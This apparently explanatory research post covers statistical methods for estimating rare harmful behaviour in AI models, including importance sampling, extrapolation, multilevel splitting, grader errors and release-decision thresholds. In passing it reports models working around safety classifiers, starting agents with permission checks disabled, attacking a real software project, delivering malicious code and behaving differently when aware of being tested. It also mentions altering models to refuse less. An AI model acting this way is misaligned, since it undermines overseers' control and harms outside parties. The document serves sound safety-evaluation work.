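With a single answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tied at about five harmful answers each. With repeated random answers, Llama-3.1-8B looked safer at first, but after about 1,000 answers per request, Qwen2.5-7B looked safer.

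Rankings can reverse like this because the number of answers sampled per request changes what the test measures. If a request has elicitation probability *p*, the chance of at least one harmful answer in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. A few requests with high probabilities can determine a model's score when the test samples one answer per request, but with 10,000 answers, almost every request with a probability well above one in 10,000 yields at least one harmful answer and adds as much to the score as a high-probability request.

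Suppose model A answers two of 100 requests harmfully half the time and never answers the others harmfully. Model B answers 70 of the 100 harmfully one time in 1,000 and never answers the other 30 harmfully. Each model's score is the share of requests that get at least one harmful answer. With one sampled answer per request, A's expected score is 1% and B's is 0.07%. With 10,000 answers per request, A's is 2% and B's is about 70%.

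The one-answer ranking better predicts how many harmful answers a model will give if most people ask once, while the other ranking better predicts what a persistent attacker can get. Partial pooling can't recover this second ranking from one answer per prompt. The single answers in the table are even less informative than randomly sampled ones, because a model that always picks the most probable word can look safe on a request that it would answer harmfully 30% of the time in normal use.

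Sampling so many answers also makes the results more sensitive to the grader's mistakes. If the grader wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, a safe model would appear to fail on 63% of the requests. Olmo-3-7B appeared to fail on only 17.9%, so the real error rate was probably much lower, at most about one in 50,000 on that model's answers if the errors were spread evenly over the requests. The grader could still be less accurate on a model that writes differently.

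### Sampling where hits are common

With *importance sampling*, an evaluator takes samples from a source that produces many hits and then corrects for having done so. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability that the tested model gives answer *x*, and let *h*(*x*) be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The rate is the sum of *P*(*x*)*h*(*x*) over all possible answers. Now take a second model, the *proposal*, which gives answer *x* with probability *Q*(*x*). Multiplying and dividing each term by *Q*(*x*) leaves the sum unchanged:

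rate = Σ *P*(*x*) × *h*(*x*) = Σ *Q*(*x*) × [*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)] × *h*(*x*).

The last expression is an average over the proposal's answers, so the evaluator can draw *n* answers from the proposal, give each harmful one a weight of *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*), add up the weights and divide by *n*. The proposal must be able to produce every harmful answer that the tested model can produce.

For an example with only two outcomes, harmful and harmless, suppose the tested model gives a harmful answer with probability 0.0001 and the proposal does so with probability 0.2. Each harmful answer gets a weight of 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005. In 500 samples, the proposal gives 100 harmful answers on average, and the estimate averages

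100 × 0.0005 / 500 = 0.0001.

A proposal that gave harmful answers half the time would produce 250 of them on average, each with a weight of 0.0002, so the estimate would again be 0.0001. Each hit counts less when the proposal produces hits more often, which makes the estimate *unbiased*, or correct on average. The choice of proposal affects only the estimate's precision. With the original proposal, 500 samples give a typical error of 9%. Ordinary sampling would need more than a million runs to match that.

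An estimate this precise also needs almost no shrinkage. Given the spread of true rates in the earlier examples, its weight would be more than 0.9999.

The example is artificial because the evaluator would have to know the rate of 0.0001 in advance to calculate the weight. In practice, there are many possible harmful answers. The evaluator can calculate a model's probability of giving any one of them by multiplying its probabilities for each successive word, without knowing the total probability of all harmful answers.

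### A less safe version as the proposal

Angell and colleagues altered a copy of each tested model to make it less likely to refuse. A stronger alteration produces more harmful answers, but those answers are less like the original model's, so the weights on them vary more. To limit this variation, they could blend the altered model with the original or let the original take over after the first few words. They chose the settings using a tenth of the requests.

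The method matched the estimates from 10,000 ordinary answers while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of around 0.0001. It also worked for flattery and made-up facts, and its advantage was larger for rarer behaviors.

Because the estimates took little compute, Angell and colleagues could also measure how much wording matters with their paraphrased requests. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated rate was about one in a million for the original wording and 19% for the worst paraphrase. Ordinary sampling showed the same pattern. With 100 answers each, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of a set of requests in their original wording and to 61% in their worst wording. A precise rate for one prompt can therefore be a poor guide to similar prompts, and evaluators still have to extrapolate to prompts they haven't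 tested.

The comparison with ordinary sampling left out requests that produced no harmful answers in 10,000 tries, so it provides little support for estimates far below one in 10,000. One published estimate is five in a trillion, which is too low to check by ordinary sampling.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, tested importance sampling on much rarer events whose rates they could establish independently. They note that the method of Angell and colleagues needs examples of the behavior to build the proposal, and these may be too rare to find. They instead train the proposal on a substitute signal that they can calculate for any output, and adjust a penalty that keeps the proposal close to the original model. For one kind of event, with rates between one in ten million and one in a billion, this was on average more than 800 times as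 efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the training. With 128 samples per estimate after training, 95% of estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true rate. But the events, such as particular words appearing in the output, were much simpler than sabotage, and the two models had only about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters.

### When a few weights dominate

An altered model may fail in different ways from the original. Suppose the original model has two ways to sabotage a task, one with a rate of 0.00001 and the other with a rate of 0.00009. The altered model uses the first in 20% of its runs and the second in only 0.01%. A run with the first gets a weight of 0.00005, while a run with the second gets 0.9.

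In 500 runs, there is a 95% chance that the second kind never appears. The estimate is then about 0.00001, a tenth of the true rate. If it appears once, that single run adds 0.9/500 to the estimate, making it about 18 times too high. The method is still unbiased, because the rare overestimates balance the common underestimates, but almost any single estimate will be badly wrong. The usual outcome also looks reassuring because it has about 100 hits, all with the same weight, and an apparent error of 9%. An evaluator could check whether several differently altered proposals give similar estimates, although all of them might miss the same kind of failure.

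Long tasks make the weights harder to control because each weight is a product of ratios, one for every word the model writes. Suppose the tested model and the proposal typically differ by about 5% in the probability of each word, and these differences are independent. If the logarithms of the weights follow a bell curve, *n* weighted samples are worth about

*n* × exp(−0.0025 × number of words)

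equally weighted ones. An answer of 100 words keeps 78% of the samples' value and one of 1,000 words keeps 8%. At 10,000 words, it takes about 70 billion samples to provide as much information as one equally weighted sample.

An AI agent can easily write that much in one task, especially if it reasons at length before acting. Switching from the proposal to the original model early would help, since all later ratios would then be 1. But the proposal could then make only the early steps toward sabotage more likely. Angell and colleagues describe how to extend their method to reasoning models and conversations, but they tested it only on single answers from models that don't reason first.

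### Extending a line from the altered model

*Logit Path Extrapolation*, a method from 2026, also uses a less safe version of the model but doesn't weight the samples. It blends the two models' scores for every possible next word. The evaluator measures how often several blends produce the behavior, plots the logarithm of the rate against the original model's share of the blend, and extends a straight line to 100%. If a 60% share gives a rate of 10% and an 80% share gives 1%, the forecast for the original model is 0.1%.

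Logit Path Extrapolation's developers tested it on Qwen 3 4B with harmful requests that the model had refused 100 times in a row. They sampled 100,000 answers per request to find which requests the model would eventually comply with, then checked how well each method identified them. Logit Path Extrapolation needed up to 30 times fewer runs than ordinary sampling and also beat importance sampling. This shows that the method can identify the riskier requests, which is easier than accurately estimating each request's compliance rate.

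The developers observed the straight line in these tests, but it isn't guaranteed to hold elsewhere. If the altered model almost always uses one kind of sabotage, the blends with plenty of hits will mostly show how often the original uses that kind, and the forecast can miss another kind that the original prefers. Enough extra runs would eventually correct this error in importance sampling, but in extrapolation, more runs of the same blends may only make the wrong forecast look more certain. Still, extrapolation needs only a pass or fail for each run, so an evaluator could apply it to long agent tasks without having to deal with unstable importance weights.

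### Copying the runs that come closest

An evaluator can also produce more hits without an altered model. *Multilevel splitting* breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. If a run has a 10% chance of reaching each of six successive stages, given that it reached the one before, the probability of reaching the last is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. The evaluator starts with 1,000 runs, keeps those that reach the first stage, copies them until there are 1,000 again, and continues from there. With independent stages, the relative error is about

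√(6 × 0.9 / (1,000 × 0.1)) = 23%.

This takes 6,000 partial runs, while ordinary sampling would need about 19 million complete runs for the same precision. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses the idea to estimate the probability that a particular word becomes a language model's top choice.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses a related method for whole answers. Suppose 100 partly written answers each have a weight of 0.01, and two of them look most likely to become harmful. The method could replace those two with 50 copies that share their total weight of 0.02, so each copy has a weight of 0.0004, and reduce the other 98 to 50 that share the remaining 0.98. The tested model then continues all 100 answers, choosing new words at random. If five of the 50 copies (10%) become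 harmful, they add 5 × 0.0004, or 0.2%, to the estimate. Without the copying, the two original answers, each with the same 10% chance, would have produced a harmful answer only about one time in five.

Liu and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased however the evaluator chooses which answers to copy. They choose based on the model's internal activity, and report more efficient and reliable estimates on several safety tasks. The tested model writes every word, so the estimate doesn't rely on an altered model that might fail differently. A poor choice of answers still wastes runs and can miss the kind of failure that matters. The method also helps little if a failure gives no early sign. For an agent task, the evaluator has to save and copy the whole test environment along with the model's text, which is much easier in a simulator than with real online services.

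### Estimates without a single bad input

All these methods have to find some examples of the behavior, or at least some in a related model. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research organization, wants to estimate the probability of catastrophic behavior without finding any input that causes it. ARC is mainly concerned about a model that behaves well whenever it detects signs of a test, because a search for bad inputs might then find none.

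The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives an example in which a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be active at once. If each is active on one input in 100 and they are independent, the probability is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. An evaluator could calculate this without ever observing a catastrophe, but the estimate is reliable only if the features are in fact independent. If they always became active together, the true probability would be one in 100. ARC describes a similar flaw in methods that analyze a network one layer at a time. If two layers calculate the same value, such a method can treat the two results as unrelated and assign a 50% probability to an event that is certain.

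Wu and Hilton, at ARC, tried early versions of this approach on small language models with one, two or four layers. They estimated how often particular words would be a model's top choice on random inputs. They ran each model about 4.3 billion times per type of input to establish the true probabilities, which were between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, but allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 runs. In one method, they split the model's internal state into two parts, assumed the parts were independent, and combined every observed first part with every observed second part, turning 65,000 observations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. This method did better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling.

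However, importance sampling can fail where ARC's approach works. If a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output, but treating the hash as random gives an easy estimate of that output's probability.

ARC has since beaten ordinary sampling in a more limited setting. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) calculates a network's average output directly from its weights, without running it. The method starts from the known distribution of inputs and works out approximately how each layer changes the averages, variances and more complex relationships among the network's values. In tests on networks with four hidden layers, it estimated probabilities of around two in a million with a typical error of less than 30%, using about as much computing power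 as 5,695 ordinary runs. That many ordinary runs would almost always produce no examples of an event that rare.

Those networks had random, untrained weights, so they couldn't do anything useful. The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that training creates structure that the approximations leave out. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher writes that ARC does not yet fully understand a single nontrivial example of finding such structure and using it in an estimate. For now, evaluators of real models still have to produce examples of the dangerous behavior to estimate its rate. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* describes a public contest, with at least $100,000 in prizes, to improve ARC's methods for random networks.

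### The danger of producing failures on purpose

Each additional hit is another instance of the behavior the evaluator is worried about. In AISI's July test, an unaltered model with internet access attacked a real software project. An altered model that attacks in a fifth of its runs would be far more dangerous in the same setup, and someone could also steal it. Splitting doesn't require an altered model, but it repeatedly copies the runs closest to an attack.

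Evaluators can limit the danger by cutting off internet access, simulating the tools and people the model interacts with, and deleting the altered model afterwards. But as in other tests, the model may recognize the simulation.

For the most severe behaviors, an evaluator can measure how often the model reaches an earlier step, such as writing malicious code, and stop each run before the model can deliver the code. If the attack requires that step, the attack's rate can't exceed the step's rate. This upper limit may be much too high, but estimating it takes fewer runs and doesn't let any attack go ahead.

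## From estimates to a release decision

Better priors and sampling improve the estimates, but an evaluator still has to decide whether to release the model, investigate it further or hold it back. In the 3-in-50 example, the pooled estimate of 1.6% is below the 2% limit, so an evaluator who looks only at that estimate releases the model. But the same analysis gives a 26.5% probability that the model's rate is above the limit. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on how bad it would be to release a model that is above the limit and how bad it would be to hold back one that is below it.

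### Counting a miss as worse than a false alarm

Suppose that missing a dangerous model is ten times as bad as investigating a safe one, and let *q* be the probability that a model is over the limit. The expected cost of investigating is 1 − *q*, since the investigation is needless only if the model is within the limit. The expected cost of not investigating is 10*q*. Investigating is therefore the better choice when

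10*q* > 1 − *q*, or *q* > 1/11,

which is about 9%. If a miss is *R* times as bad as a needless investigation, the threshold is 1/(1 + *R*).

The ordinary pooled analysis gives a probability of 26.5% for the model with three hits, far above the threshold. That analysis is good enough for this decision, even though its prior assigns almost no probability to dangerous models. The mixture prior raises the probability to 58% and leads to the same decision.

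| Hits in 50 runs | Pooled estimate | Probability that the rate exceeds 2% | Investigate if a miss is at least this many times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 0.7% | 152 |
| 1 | 0.8% | 4.0% | 24 |
| 2 | 1.2% | 12% | 7.1 |
| 3 | 1.6% | 26.5% | 2.8 |
| 4 | 2.0% | 44% | 1.3 |
| 5 | 2.4% | 62% | 0.6 |

With a cost ratio of ten, the evaluator investigates any model with two or more hits. If the evaluator investigated only when the posterior mean exceeded the limit, it would take five hits to trigger an investigation, and a model with four would pass despite a 44% chance of being over the limit.

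Among the earlier 10,000 models with rates that follow Beta(1, 199), evaluators using the posterior-mean rule would investigate three and find two of the 180 that are over the limit. With the 9% rule, they would investigate about 400 and find 63. If each miss counts as ten points and each needless investigation as one, the total penalty falls from about 1,780 to 1,500. The 9% rule still misses most of the dangerous models because they produced no more than one hit in 50 runs, and finding them takes more runs.

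The ratio of ten is a judgment about harm and can't be estimated from the data. An evaluator who considers a miss 30 times as bad should investigate after a single hit. If a miss is more than 152 times as bad, even 50 runs without a hit are too little evidence to stop testing.

### Scores that give the worst outcomes more weight

The 9% rule counts every hit equally, although one act of sabotage may do far more damage than another. If an evaluator can grade severity, a score can reflect it. One such score is *conditional value at risk*, the average of the worst share of outcomes, such as the worst 5%. A *spectral risk measure* generalizes this to a weighted average of all outcomes, with weights that never decrease as outcomes get worse. Conditional value at risk gives equal weight to every outcome in the worst share and zero weight to the rest.

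Suppose three systems each do 100 runs, and a grader rates the damage in each run from 0 to 100. System A's damage is 1 in every run. System B's is 50 in two runs and 0 in the others, and system C's is 100 in one run and 0 in the others. The spectral measure in the table gives the five worst runs weights of 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15, with the largest weight on the worst run.

| System | Mean damage | Average of the worst 5% | Spectral measure |
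|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 20 | 30 |
| C | 1 | 20 | 33 |

The mean can't separate the three systems, and the average of the worst 5% can't separate B from C.

These measures add nothing when each run is scored only as a hit or a miss. At a hit rate of 6%, all of the worst 5% of runs are hits, so the tail average is 100%, the same as at a hit rate of 50%. These measures also don't remove the noise that comes with small samples. The worst 5% of 50 runs is two or three runs, so a tail average is about as noisy as a count of hits.

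*Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2023) was an early application of these methods to language models. The researchers compared twelve models on 5,000 instructions and combined eight automatic quality measures into one score. Flan-T5 came sixth by mean win rate, which counts how often a model beats the others. It came close to last when they compared each model's average score over its worst outcomes, at every cutoff from the very worst outcomes to all of them. A win rate treats a narrow loss and a disastrous one alike. But Flan-T5 also ranked near the bottom when they compared whole distributions without extra weight on the tail, so the example is stronger evidence against win rates than for tail averages.

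*SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) scores eleven models on 901 socially sensitive prompts and uses the average of the worst 5% as its main measure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a slightly lower mean risk score than Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.449 against 0.463) but a higher tail average (3.78 against 3.50). No other pair of models in the table changes order between the two measures, so the tail average added little to this ranking. It may be more useful in the paper's proposed exclusion rule, which rejects any model whose tail average exceeds a fixed limit, whatever its mean.

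The choice between a tail measure and an average mattered much more for agents that work in steps. In *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026) built a safeguard that samples several possible outcomes of an agent's next action and scores how harmful each would be. If a spectral measure of the worst outcomes exceeds what is left of the risk budget for the whole task, the safeguard rejects the action and the agent tries another. In tests on four models with malicious instructions planted in the prompt, attacks succeeded 45% of the time on average. With an ordinary average in place of the tail measure, attacks succeeded 79% of the time, about as often as with no defense (77%), and the models did somewhat worse on ordinary tasks. The result concerns rare outcomes of a single step, however. The attacks themselves were not rare, so it may not apply to a model that misbehaves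 in one run out of 1,000.

### When most flagged runs are harmless

All of these scores depend on the grader being right. In the earlier example of a faulty grader, 0.1% of runs are true hits and the grader flags 1% of harmless runs. If it also catches 90% of the true hits, 100,000 runs produce 90 real flags and 999 false ones. Only about 8% of the flagged runs are real, and the apparent rate is about eleven times the true rate.

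When a behavior is this rare, false flags distort the measured rate far more than missed cases do. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe how Pinterest uses a language model as a grader to measure the share of views that go to forbidden content. They calculate that at a true rate of 0.1%, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the flags false. A grader that misses 10% of the real cases, by contrast, lowers the measured rate by only a tenth.

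Pooling doesn't remove the grader's false flags. If the grader flags 1% of harmless runs, a harmless model has a 1.4% chance of getting three or more flags in 50 runs. If twenty harmless models are tested with 50 runs each, the chance that at least one of them gets three or more flags is about one in four. When a model gets three flags, the first step should therefore be to read those three transcripts. The twenty models together would produce only about ten false flags, so a person can check every one.

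With more runs, an evaluator can pass the flagged transcripts to a second grader. If the second grader has the same error rates as the first and their errors are independent, it confirms 81 of the 90 real hits and only about ten of the 999 false flags, so 89% of the confirmed flags are real. But two similar language models may misclassify the same transcripts, and if the second grader repeats half of the first one's false flags, only 14% of the confirmed flags are real. The second grader also doesn't receive the ten real hits that the first one missed.

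Missed detections matter most when a test finds nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a language model that judged customer transactions and recognized only about a fifth of the known defect patterns. If a judge with that detection rate flags none of 50 runs, the upper bound on the true rate is about 29%, compared with 6% for a perfect grader. Calculating that bound requires knowing what share of defects the judge misses, which someone has to measure by checking cases by hand.

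Statistical correction can adjust the total without identifying which flags are real. The *Rogan-Gladen estimator*, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to language-model graders, is

true rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) / (share of hits caught − false-positive rate).

In the example, this gives (1.089% − 1%) / (90% − 1%), or 0.1%, the correct rate. But if the evaluator believes the false-positive rate is 0.9%, the estimate doubles to 0.2%, and at 1.1% it becomes negative. To measure a false-positive rate of 1% with a standard error of 0.1 points, the evaluator needs about 10,000 hand-checked harmless transcripts, and that error is still as large as the true rate of dangerous behavior.

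*Counting the Uncounted* (2026) faced this difficulty when it used a classifier to find mentions of pregnancy in police reports of car crashes. Because a correction would be meaningless at a rate near one in 1,000, it selected a group of reports in which mentions were far more common, corrected the count only within that group, and estimated the cases outside it separately. An evaluator could similarly start with the transcripts in which a model contacted an outside server, then check a random sample of the others for attacks that this selection missed.

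Another correction, *prediction-powered inference*, takes the grader's average over all runs and adds the average difference between human and machine grades on a random subset. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, shows that without some such correction, significance tests on machine grades produce too many false findings. For many numerical scores, the problem is worst when the grader agrees almost perfectly with humans. Such a grader can still have a small bias toward one model's style, which can look like a real difference between models. The AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* proposes estimating the grader's biases and the models' performance in one statistical analysis, since machine graders tend to give higher grades to models from their own family.

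When hits are rare, these corrections still need a lot of human work. In the example, prediction-powered inference with 2,000 hand-checked runs would have a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points, twice the true rate. Reading the flagged transcripts takes less work and also shows what the model did.

### Two reports from the same runs

An evaluator can use the same runs for ranking and for safety but report the results separately. The ranking report contains the pooled estimates and their intervals. The safety report gives each model's confirmed hits and total runs, an interval based only on those runs, the probability of exceeding the limit, and any alarms. It also lists hits that require review after a single case and the results of the outlier tests.

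In the ranking report, the model with three hits has an estimated rate of 1.6%, the highest of the twenty. For the same model, the safety report lists three hits in 50 runs, a 95% interval from 1.3% to 16.5%, a 26.5% probability that its rate exceeds the limit, and an instruction to investigate.

Reporting two numbers for one model could confuse readers, and a company could quote whichever looks better. Paddock and colleagues preferred a single set of estimates partly because it is easier to communicate. But readers can't tell from a single number whether an estimate of 1.6% came from three hits in 50 runs or 18 in 1,000, and the chance of being over the limit is about twice as high in the first case.

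Before the first run, the evaluator should settle the limit, the cost ratio, the list of behaviors that always require review, the number of extra runs after an alarm, and who makes the final decision. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues set a threshold for each policy, and the system alerts a named employee when a weekly change exceeds it. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of an Anthropic safety document, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the company's new model did not reach its next threshold for biological danger, but objects that readers can't tell what score would have reached it. Without a stated threshold, an outsider can't check whether the company moved it after seeing the results.

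The next step is to do extra runs. If the model with three hits gets 50 more runs and all are clean, its pooled estimate falls to 1.3%, but there is still a 15% chance that it is over the limit. It takes about 90 clean runs to bring that chance below 9%. If the first 50 extra runs produce three more hits, the chance rises to 61%. The extra runs should cover the same range of tasks as the first ones. Rerunning only the tasks that produced hits helps explain the behavior, but those runs belong in a separate count because they measure a different rate.

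The final release decision needs its own ratio for weighing the two possible errors, because holding back a safe model is worse than testing it for another day. If releasing a dangerous model is only twice as bad as holding back a safe one, the threshold is 33%, so a company could release a model with a 26.5% chance of being over the limit. A company that chooses such a ratio should have to disclose it.

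### Rare behavior in Anthropic's reports

Anthropic's recent publications contain parts of both reports. Its *System Card* (2026), a document describing a new model's tests and risks, covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. According to its summary, monitoring inside the company caught the model working around safety classifiers and, very rarely, starting other agents with permission checks disabled. These cases made up "fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions", but the summary doesn't give the number of cases or completions. If there were ten million completions, there could be nearly 1,000 cases. The total presumably also includes many completions in which the model had no restriction to work around.

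An overall average has hidden a large difference between models at least once. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, it reported that the model showed a low level of misaligned behavior in an automated assessment, similar to Opus 4.8's. In AISI's October test, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs and Opus 4.8 in 8%. Both results can be correct because the assessment covered several kinds of behavior while AISI's challenges concentrated on one, but nobody could have predicted the difference from the overall level.

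The system card for Mythos 5.2 uses a score that better preserves high values. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that a grader rates each transcript from 1 to 10 on whether the model's awareness of being tested shaped its actions, and the card gives the share rated 6 or higher. That share was 43%, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. Mild transcripts can't average out severe ones in such a score, although it treats a 6 and a 10 alike. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behavior, which readers need to judge the other results.

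Anthropic also publishes individual cases. It reported the raw count of Mythos 5's unauthorized actions, nine in 43 runs, and its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several less serious incidents, including one kind in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website. The company intends to publish such reports more often, between its system cards and the risk reports it issues every three to six months.

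Anthropic states its overall conclusions about risk in words rather than numbers. Its April 2026 risk update mentioned "active obfuscation in rare cases" by earlier versions of a model and rated the overall risk as very low, though higher than for previous models. By September, the company had raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misaligned behavior to "low", citing its uncertainty after the hacking incidents. A handful of cases therefore changed the assessment, as they should in an alarm system. But readers can't tell from a change from "very low" to "low" what probability the company has in mind or what further incident would change its decision to release.

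### When people stop listening to alarms

The 9% rule produces many false alarms. In the earlier group of 10,000 models, about five of every six investigations would find a model within the limit. With the grader in the example, eleven of every twelve flags are false. A safety team that sees mostly false alarms may begin to dismiss the true ones. If it stops reading its alerts altogether, it is worse off than if it had received fewer.

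An evaluator can include this effect when weighing a miss against a needless investigation. If lost attention makes a needless investigation twice as bad, a miss is only five times as bad as a needless investigation, and the threshold rises from 9% to 17%. Two hits in 50 runs then no longer trigger an investigation, but three still do.

The 9% rule also raises few enough alarms to investigate before release. A typical round of twenty models leads to fewer than one investigation on average, and each investigation starts with reading just two or three transcripts. After an alarm at Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues have the language model grade the same items again and send the most influential ones to experts before accepting that anything has changed. Most false positives turn out to be borderline cases, which the team uses to improve the grader's instructions.

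Improving the detector is usually better than raising the threshold, because a higher threshold also misses more dangerous cases. Anthropic partly took this approach with the filters that block hacking requests to Fable 5.1. It chose a wider safety margin because the model was more capable, and accepted that the filters would block some harmless requests. It also reduced false positives compared with Fable 5 at launch.

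The objection is much stronger after release, because at a million runs a day the same grader produces about 10,000 false flags. If a second grader with the same error rate rechecked those flags and made its mistakes independently, about 100 would remain, which a team could read. But if it repeated half of the first grader's mistakes, about 5,000 would remain. Before relying on a second grader at that scale, a company needs to measure how often the two make the same mistake.
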